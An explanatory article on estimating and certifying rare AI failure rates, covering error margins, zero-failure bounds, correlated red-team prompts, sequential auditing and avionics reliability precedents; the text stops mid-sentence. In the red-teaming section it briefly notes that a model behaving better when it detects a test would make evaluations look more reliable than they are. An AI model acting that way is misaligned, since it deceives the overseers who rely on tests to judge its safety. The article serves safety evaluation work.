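# Certifying rare AI failure rates with absolute and relative error margins

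## What a failure rate is and two ways to be wrong about it

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one use of it goes wrong. Developers estimate it before release by running the system on test inputs and counting the failures. A rough estimate is enough for many purposes, but not when people use the system so heavily that even a tiny rate produces many failures, or when a single failure does real damage, as when an agent leaks credentials or deletes a database. Anthropic's research post *Forecasting rare behaviors* notes that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while the deployed model might process billions of queries a day.

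Suppose a developer expects 100 million requests in some period and will accept at most 100 serious failures among them. The developer's tolerance, T, is then 100 divided by 100 million, which is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. T is the highest failure rate at which deployment would be acceptable, and it is fixed before any testing starts. Meeting this tolerance does not guarantee that a period will have at most 100 failures. If the true rate p equals T and requests fail independently, the number of failures averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so about 47 percent of such periods would still have more than 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a daily version. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average (though any given day has only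 a 63 percent chance of at least one).

### Four choices that fix the number

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a failure rate depends on the model together with the procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol used to test it. Changing any of these testing choices changes the rate even if the model stays the same, so the rate is not a property of the model alone, though people often quote it as one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence clear with a formal set-up. Inputs come from a fixed deployment distribution, the system turns each input into an output, partly at random, and a function returns 1 if the output contains a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is the probability that the function returns 1. It is undefined until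 someone specifies the population of uses, what counts as one trial, the judge that labels outputs, and the settings under which the system generates them.

OpenAI's study of its own traffic, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), is an example of a full specification. The researchers used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, excluding business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and anything with a file attachment. Each trial was the final assistant turn of a conversation, generated in an environment built to resemble production. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the answers using a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The researchers state that the rates best represent this filtered traffic, so a developer whose users mostly attach files can learn little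 from them.

Each of the four choices can change the result substantially, and the unit of trial is the easiest to overlook. If each response fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, a conversation of 20 responses fails with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The tolerance has to change too, because 100 million responses make only 5 million conversations. For an agent, Li and colleagues allow the trial to be an entire working session with its log of actions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) bundles several answers into one trial. The model solves the same arithmetic problem up to 24 times, and the trial fails only if the majority answer is wrong. Voting filters out occasional slips, so the paper's figure is a failure rate for the voting system and would be wrong for a product that answers once.

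A more consequential mismatch occurs in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on the same Llama 2 model, with reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first attack got 392 answers per harmful request and counted as a success if any of them was harmful, while the second got only one answer per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, it has a 98 percent chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. Much of the gap could therefore come from the counting rule, and we can't tell from the two percentages which attack was better.

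The judge matters for a similar reason. Angell and colleagues used one that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful; had they put the line at 0.5, no rate could have fallen and some would probably have risen. (A judge can also simply be mistaken, which at very low rates becomes a serious problem of its own.)

The failure rate also depends on the sampling settings, chiefly temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts was about 5.5 percent at temperature zero and rose with temperature. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, by contrast, the chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20 percent across most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures.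 Even while this average was flat, many prompts became less likely to draw a harmful answer, while others went from almost no chance of drawing one to a slight chance.

### Many prompts, or one prompt many times

An average over prompts can thus stay the same while the prompts change, so two quantities that are both called the failure rate need to be kept apart. The first, q(x), is the chance that one answer to a particular prompt x is a failure. Angell and colleagues call it query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call much the same thing elicitation probability. The second, the population rate p, is the average of q(x) over all prompts, each weighted by how often users send it.

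Some research isolates one of the two sources of randomness, the prompt or the answer. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies models that always output the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Each prompt then has only one possible answer, so q(x) is either 0 or 1 and p is the share of prompts that trigger the behavior. Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and study how the answers vary. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0 and 27.1 percent. These figures don't estimate how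 often users would meet a harmful answer, because all the requests were harmful and the larger figures count a request as failed even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. They do show that a prompt that looks safe after one try may have a small but nonzero q(x).

Two imaginary systems show the practical difference. In the first, every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer. In the second, one prompt in a million fails every time and the rest never do. Both have p = 10⁻⁶, and both would give the developer about 100 failures in 100 million requests. If the developer tests each system with 1,000 prompts drawn from the population and asks each prompt 1,000 times, the million answers from the first system should contain about one failure. The second system will almost certainly show none, because the chance that the 1,000 prompts include a bad one is only about one in a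 thousand, and repeating the other prompts reveals nothing about the bad ones. For this developer, then, only new prompts count as new trials. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations of uncertainty.

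### Absolute and relative error

Once the four choices are made, a test reports an estimate, p̂ ("p-hat"), which will differ from the true rate p. The absolute error is the difference between them, |p̂ − p|. The relative error is that difference as a fraction of the true rate, |p̂ − p| / p. If the estimate is 3 in a million and the true rate is 2 in a million, the absolute error is only 1 in a million, but the relative error is 50 percent.

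A developer can set a limit on either: an absolute margin ε_a, or a relative margin ε_r. Since any test can be unlucky, the limit comes with an error probability δ, the chance over repeated tests that the estimate falls outside the margin. Confidence is 1 − δ. In these symbols, the standard requirement in the study of rare events, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, state it, is

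P(|p̂ − p| > ε_r · p) ≤ δ, with ε_r between 0 and 1.

They choose the relative form because an estimate of a tiny failure rate is of little use unless its error is small compared with the rate itself. Under this rule, an estimate of zero always fails when the true rate p is above zero, because its relative error is 100 percent.

Williams and colleagues measure how close two rates are by dividing the larger by the smaller. An estimate of half the true rate and an estimate of double the true rate are then both off by a factor of two, though their relative errors are 50 and 100 percent. A rate of zero would make this ratio infinite, so before dividing they replace K/N, the observed rate for K failures in N trials, with (K + ½)/(N + 1).

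How large these errors are likely to be follows from a short calculation. The simplest test is direct sampling: draw n independent trials from the population, count the failures, and divide by n. Each trial is a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n such trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the absolute error:

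standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ √(p/n) when p is small.

Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures in the test. So relative precision depends on how many failures the test turns up, and hardly at all on how many successes surround them. A hundred expected failures give a relative standard error of 10 percent, whether they come from ten thousand trials or ten billion. Solving for n gives the size of test a developer needs:

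n ≈ 1/(p × error²), where the error is relative.

With n held at 10,000 trials, a respectable size for an evaluation, the two kinds of error part ways as failures get rarer.

| True rate p | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Standard error (absolute) | Relative standard error | Trials needed for 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | under 0.01% | 0.001 | 10% | 10⁴ |
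| 10⁻³ | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.0003 | 32% | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 37% | 0.0001 | 100% | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 90% | 0.00003 | 316% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 99% | 0.00001 | 1,000% | 10⁸ |

Going down the table, the absolute error falls by a factor of a hundred while the relative error rises by the same factor. Judged by absolute error alone, rare failures would seem easy to measure. In the last row, the test cannot produce a good estimate even by luck. Its possible results are 0, 1 in 10,000, 2 in 10,000 and so on, so every result is either zero or at least a hundred times too high. Tuffin (2015), in *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, notes that the usual confidence interval for such events mostly comes out as (0, 0), which has no width. L'Ecuyer (2011), in *Approximate Zero-Variance Simulation in Rare Event Settings*, suggests a benchmark of estimating zero without running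 a test. At p = 10⁻⁶ that guess is wrong by 10⁻⁶, while the typical error of the 10,000-trial test is ten times larger. Direct sampling becomes more accurate than the guess only once n exceeds about 1/p, here a million trials.

The developer with a tolerance of one in a million needs about 100 million trials to get a relative standard error of 10 percent at that rate, which is as many as the deployment itself will handle in the whole period. Even then, about a third of estimates will miss by more than one standard error. Staying within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 380 million trials by Tuffin's formula, which multiplies the count by 1.96². Bai and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder bound that does not rely on the errors following a bell curve, and get 2 billion, which is certainly enough but far more than necessary.

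An absolute margin helps here only if it is small compared with T. Suppose a test reports a failure rate of 0 ± 0.001. That is accurate by most standards, to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the developer can't use it. The result fits a true rate of 0.001 as well as it fits a rate of zero, and a rate of 0.001 would mean 100,000 serious failures in the period, a thousand times the limit.

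Requiring relative accuracy is a mistake when failures are extremely rare. A system with a true failure rate of 10⁻¹² would produce an average of 0.0001 failures over 100 million requests, or one failure in every ten thousand such periods. Estimating that rate to within 10 percent would take about 10¹⁴ trials, a million times the deployment's traffic, and wouldn't change the decision, because the developer would deploy at either 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁹. If the system never fails, no non-zero estimate can have a good relative error, as *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) points out. A sensible rule would let the developer meet either the absolute or the relative margin, whichever is easier at the rate in question.

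Often the developer does not need an estimate of p, only good evidence that p is below T. An upper bound can provide this evidence. It is a number computed from the test data that lies above the true rate with confidence 1 − δ. The standard one is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. It is the rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed drops to δ. One failure in 10,000 trials gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴ and, at 95 percent confidence, an upper bound of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. The developer accepts the system if the bound is at or below T, but this bound is about 470 times T.

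*Available Guardrails* finds that a system's chance of passing such a test falls sharply as its true failure rate approaches the limit. With 100 million trials, the developer could see up to 83 failures and still have a 95 percent upper bound below one in a million. A system with a true rate of 0.9 in a million meets the developer's standard but would pass about one time in four.

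## A red-team run with no failures

The upper bound is simplest to work out when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose a red team runs n independent trials and the system passes every one. A system with failure rate p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that last probability to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

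When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, so some of the series were too small to rule out a very dangerous operation.

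The bound is pessimistic and a poor estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent for radiology. The old agent caused serious reactions in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old risk, though nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a prior, a probability distribution for what people believed about the risk beforehand, and update it with the data. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, their 95 percent limit is 0.11 percent.

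When a test finds no failures, the limit on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Even the standard priors for expressing ignorance gave limits from almost zero to 1.8 percent. A developer with an optimistic prior could certify a system after far fewer trials, but a regulator who didn't share that prior would have little reason to accept the result.

### Allowing for a few failures

If k of the n trials fail, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p that solves

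Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where the left side is the chance of at most k failures and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. With k = 0 only one term is left, and the equation turns back into the one for a clean run. For rare failures the answer is close to a multiplier divided by n, and the multiplier depends only on k. The Particle Data Group (2026), which publishes reference tables for physicists, lists multipliers of 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 for zero, one and two failures. A single failure in 3 million trials thus raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.58 in a million.

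These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided interval splits the 5 percent between its two ends, which raises the multiplier for a clean run to 3.69. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval for the answers to a single prompt, and its lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer turns up. The paper gets a better lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adding up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The sum can't exceed the true rate, because any harmful answers the search misses would only add to it.

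Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the bell curve, the Wald interval: p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Because it estimates the spread from the observed failures, it is unreliable when there are few and useless when there are none. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often a nominal 95 percent Wald interval would contain a true rate of 0.005. The interval would contain it 94.5 percent of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2 percent with 592. The drop comes from runs with exactly one failure, which make up about 15 percent of all runs. Their intervals reach up to about 2.96/n, which at 592 trials is just below 0.005, so they all miss the true rate. For any fixed number of trials, the chance that the interval contains the true rate approaches zero as the rate does. Textbooks often advise using the interval only when np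 is at least 5 or 10, but nobody can check that without knowing p. The Clopper-Pearson bound holds with at least its stated confidence, though it is often higher than it needs to be.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the formula for the interval matters less than the margin of error. A margin of 0.04 around a rate of one half takes about 600 trials. With 600 trials, the Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.1 about 94 percent of the time, a rate of 0.001 only 45 percent of the time, and a rate of one in a million 0.1 percent of the time. Tightening the margin to 0.0004 takes 6 million trials and raises the figure for the one-in-a-million rate to 93 percent, but the interval then runs from zero to about 0.0004, or 400 times the rate. McGrath and Burke propose setting the margin as a fraction of the rate instead, between 0.1 and 0.5.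 All four formulas they compare give similar results when the test is large enough to meet that margin.

Their sample-size formula is the same as Tuffin's. For a failure rate of one in a million and a relative margin of 0.5, the loosest they recommend, it gives about 15 million trials, which should produce about 15 failures. A run with no failures can therefore give an upper bound on the failure rate but can't measure it. The formula also needs a guess at p before the test. The developer can use T, but if the true rate is lower, the test will be too small to reach the relative margin.

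### The chance that a good system passes

For the developer with a tolerance of one in a million, the rule of three requires about 3.0 million trials without a failure. A system with a true rate of T or more then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. But the test is still very likely to reject a good system. A system with a true rate of T/2 would cause about 50 serious failures in the period, half the number the developer will accept, but it averages 1.5 failures in 3.0 million trials and has only a 22 percent chance of passing. To have a 95 percent chance, a system would need a true rate of about T/58.

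The developer can improve these odds by running more trials and allowing some failures. Each plan below limits the chance of accepting a system whose failure rate is T to 5 percent.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at T/2 | Chance of passing at T/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | over 99.9% |
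| 22 | 31.4 million | 95% | over 99.9% |

The last row can be checked with a rough calculation. Let m = nT be the expected number of failures at rate T, and treat the counts as bell curves. The cutoff has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below m, so that a system at T passes only 5 percent of the time. It also has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above m/2, so that a system at T/2 passes 95 percent of the time:

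m − 1.645√m = m/2 + 1.645√(m/2).

The solution is m ≈ 31.5, or about 31 million trials.

This is ten times the size of the zero-failure test because telling T/2 from T requires relative accuracy. Twenty-two failures in 31.4 million trials is a rate of about 0.7T. The test reaches the right verdict only if its estimate is no more than about 40 percent too high when the true rate is T/2, and no more than about 30 percent too low when it is T. The same percentages would apply if T were one in a thousand or one in a billion. At T/2, the expected number of failures is 15.7, which gives a 95 percent relative margin of 1.96/√15.7, or 49 percent, almost exactly the loosest that McGrath and Burke recommend. Passing a system at 0.9T just as reliably would take about a billion trials, ten times the traffic of the whole period. A system that is far better than it has to be needs far fewer trials. At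 T/10, it passes 97 percent of the time with 6.3 million.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur approaches clean runs from another direction and asks how far they should move someone who is unsure whether a system is safe. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p_u and an acceptable rate r·p_u, and usually sets r to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the chance of getting it under the elevated rate divided by the chance under the acceptable one:

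Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − r·p_u)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−n · p_u · (1 − r)).

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is dangerous by Λ₀ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.001, Λ₀ for a run on AdvBench with no failures is 0.77, which would lower a 50 percent probability that the system is dangerous only to about 44 percent.

Kaur turns this into a boundary. Suppose a laboratory can afford at most N trials and wants a clean run to multiply the odds by τ or less. This is possible only if the elevated rate is above

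p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials and τ is one half, the boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Below that rate, even a clean run can't halve the odds that the system is dangerous, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence. She derives τ from how bad each of the two mistakes is. If releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 clean trials for an elevated rate of 1 percent, 92,097 for one in 10,000, and about 9.2 million for one in a million. The developer's 3.0 million clean trials are enough for a 95 percent bound at T, but they reduce the odds that the rate is T rather than T/2 by a factor of only 4.5.

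Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has exactly one failure. She measures the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Her figures for 520 trials with r = 0.5 are below, along with the hypothesis each result supports.

| Elevated rate | Clean run | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.779 bits for the lower rate | 2.772 bits for the lower rate |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 1.882 bits for the lower rate | 0.879 bits for the lower rate |
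| 10⁻³ | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the elevated rate |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the elevated rate |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the elevated rate |

The two results carry equal weight when the elevated rate is 1.33 × 10⁻³. Kaur correctly concludes that above this rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. But in the top two rows, one failure in 520 is fewer than we would expect even at the lower rate, so it also counts in the system's favor. A single failure counts against the system, yet is weaker evidence than a clean run, only when the elevated rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in a thousand. In the lower rows, which matter more for rare failures, a clean run barely changes the odds of danger, while one failure nearly doubles them.

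Kaur then audits eight public evaluation suites by calculating how often each would detect that a new model fails half as often as an old one whose failure rate is 1 percent. The chance ranges from 14.9 percent for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench (2,100 questions), and is 22.6 percent for AdvBench. Reaching 80 percent would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Bounding a single model's failure rate takes fewer prompts. If the true rate is 1 percent, 299 prompts keep the chance of a run with no failures below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a model would still complete AdvBench with no failures 59.4 percent of the time. A run with no failures on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent on the failure rate, about 5,700 times the developer's tolerance.

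For the audit, Kaur assumes the failure rates and uses only the number of prompts from each suite. Some of the suites don't measure harmful answers (XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests). So the audit shows which claims a suite is large enough to support, but it doesn't rank the suites by quality.

Her other main claim is that a red-team campaign's ability to distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones matters more than its success rate. Suppose a campaign would break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If it fails to break the model, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at an elevated rate of 0.001. If the campaign would break both kinds of model 90 percent of the time, its failure is no evidence either way. These numbers are illustrative. To measure the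 success rate against dangerous models, a laboratory needs a model it knows is dangerous, and the rate against acceptable models is even harder to establish. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the campaign look more discriminating than it is. Even a highly discriminating campaign can't show that p is below one in a million unless the developer can show how the campaign's verdict of "dangerous" or "acceptable" relates to the failure rate in use.

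All these results depend on which two hypotheses are compared. The developer's 3.0 million clean trials reduce the odds of T by a factor of 20 if the alternative is a system that never fails, but by a factor of only 1.35 if the alternative is 0.9T. Kaur's boundary also shifts with the alternative, so it means little until someone has justified the choice of r.

A run with no failures also bounds the failure rate only for the population that supplied the prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

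### Prompts that repeat one another

The rule of three and Kaur's formulas assume independent trials, but red teams often write a template and produce many variations on it. Suppose the developer's 3.0 million prompts consist of 30,000 templates with 100 paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a template always pass or fail together. The test then has 30,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in 10,000, a hundred times T.

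Usually the paraphrases agree only partly. The standard correction gives an effective sample size of

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Kaur's example of 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 leaves 29 percent of the nominal sample. Correlations in real benchmarks can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9. Its effective size is roughly 130 questions, a fortieth of the nominal number. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, repeated trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48.

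Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, identify families from the text itself by grouping prompts with similar meanings. They treat each family as sharing one success rate and find that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 3.0 million trials without a failure would support a bound no tighter than about 5.6 in a million.

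The bound still holds if the developer draws prompts at random from real traffic. Some prompts will be near-duplicates because users send similar requests, but the draws are independent. The correction matters when people or programs write families of similar prompts.

The correlation can't be estimated from a clean run, because every result is the same. *ClawsBench* handles dependence by resampling whole tasks and measuring how much the average varies, but in a run without failures every resample would also show none. The developer has to use a correlation from an earlier system or a similar test. Kaur warns against putting n_eff into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a count of independent trials, and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between families. Even when the size of the correlation is unknown, the true bound is higher than 3/n, because correlated results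 make a clean run more likely at any given failure rate.

Sampling several answers to each prompt can cause confusion even when a test finds failures. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts rather than answers. The figures give a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that draw harmful answers, but they aren't enough to calculate how often a single answer is harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

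### Stopping when the result looks good

The Clopper-Pearson bound also assumes that the developer chose n before starting. Suppose the red team plans 3.0 million trials, finds one failure, and uses the multipliers to extend the run to 4.74 million. If no second failure appears, the bound is back at T. If one does, the team extends the run again, to 6.30 million. Each bound would be valid if the developer had planned that number of trials from the beginning. But a system whose failure rate is exactly T has a 5 percent chance of passing at the first stop, and each extension gives it another chance. The probability that it passes rises to 7.6 percent by the second stop and 9.4 percent by the third. Discarding a failed run and starting again is worse, because a system at T has a better than even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts.

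Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks after every observation, and is willing to continue forever, will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Their method's guarantee holds however the tester decides when to stop. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95 percent confidence whenever the stake reaches 20.

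In the running example, the developer bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is T or more. The simplest bet that Zhou and colleagues describe uses a likelihood ratio. If the developer bets on a rate of T/2, each failure halves the stake and each success multiplies it by (1 − T/2)/(1 − T), or about 1 + T/2. The stake reaches 20 after 6.0 million clean trials, and each failure adds about 1.4 million to the number needed. If the system's true rate is T/2, the stake will always reach 20 eventually. This takes 19.5 million trials on average, well below the fixed plan's 31.4 million, though an unlucky run can take much longer. The developer could also bet that the system never fails. The stake would then reach 20 after 3.0 million clean trials, but a single failure would reduce it to zero. This bet is exactly the zero-failure test, so that test is already safe to monitor continuously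 as long as the first failure ends it permanently.

Some anytime-valid bounds are far too loose for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one for the failure rate on a single prompt, with a margin of

√(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)).

The margin depends on n but not on how rare failures are, so it behaves like an absolute margin. Shrinking it to one in a million takes about 3.7 trillion trials, even if none fails. A method for rare failures has to use the small variance of rare events, as the likelihood-ratio bet does.

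Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each new test case based on earlier results, as red teams do. An auditor who seeks out hard cases can't estimate the average failure rate p. The method instead tests whether any group of inputs above a chosen minimum size performs worse than a set threshold, and it can sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. If the system passes, the auditor has shown that their search strategy didn't find a bad group. The conclusion extends to the whole system only if that strategy would, with enough trials, find any bad group that exists.

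## Flight software and driverless cars: rates too small to test

Aircraft engineers faced failure rates too small to test decades before anyone deployed a language model. The best-known target for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems. The official target excludes software faults, which leaves open how to certify a flight computer.

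### Why testing can't reach the target

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure. Observing that failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Flight computers cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Establishing an upper bound would also take too long. The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy.

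Testing is difficult largely because a flight computer has to act so often. At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's limit allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing would drop from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Language models are closer to this easier case. The developer's tolerance of one in a million applies to a whole request, and many copies of the model can answer test requests at once, so 3.0 million trials are feasible.

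Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli try this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

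Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a perfect record says about the future. They start with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally credible before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. To have a 50 percent chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. A stronger prior would improve these odds, but an assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must already believe before the test that the median is about a million.

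### Evidence from outside the test

Aviation authorities rely on good engineering practice. DO-178B, the guidance for avionics software, sets no numerical error rate because its drafters found no method that could establish one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini evaluate this reliance on process by treating each past project as a trial. If a development method has met the target on all of n projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the assessor knows the old systems met the target.

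In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that engineers still don't agree on what following the recommended practices shows about a system's dependability. They argue that good practice is evidence that software may have no faults, which is different from evidence that its failure rate is below a given level. An assessor could be 90 percent sure that a program is fault-free and still know nothing about how often it fails if it isn't.

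Redundancy can justify a much lower estimate of the failure rate, but only if the redundant parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three separately written versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the answer. Each version fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run, a rate high enough to test. The system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If they fail independently, the probability of that is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, which comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

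In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would if the versions failed independently. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that redundancy gives some gain over a single version. But a developer can't claim the 3p² failure rate that independence would give without measuring how often versions fail together, and joint failures are also rare. If they occur once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing has a 92 percent chance of showing none.

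Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to use outside evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only a few beliefs, mainly a confidence θ that the system meets a design goal g stricter than the tolerance T. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the least favorable conclusion. For a clean run, that prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above T, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most T is at least

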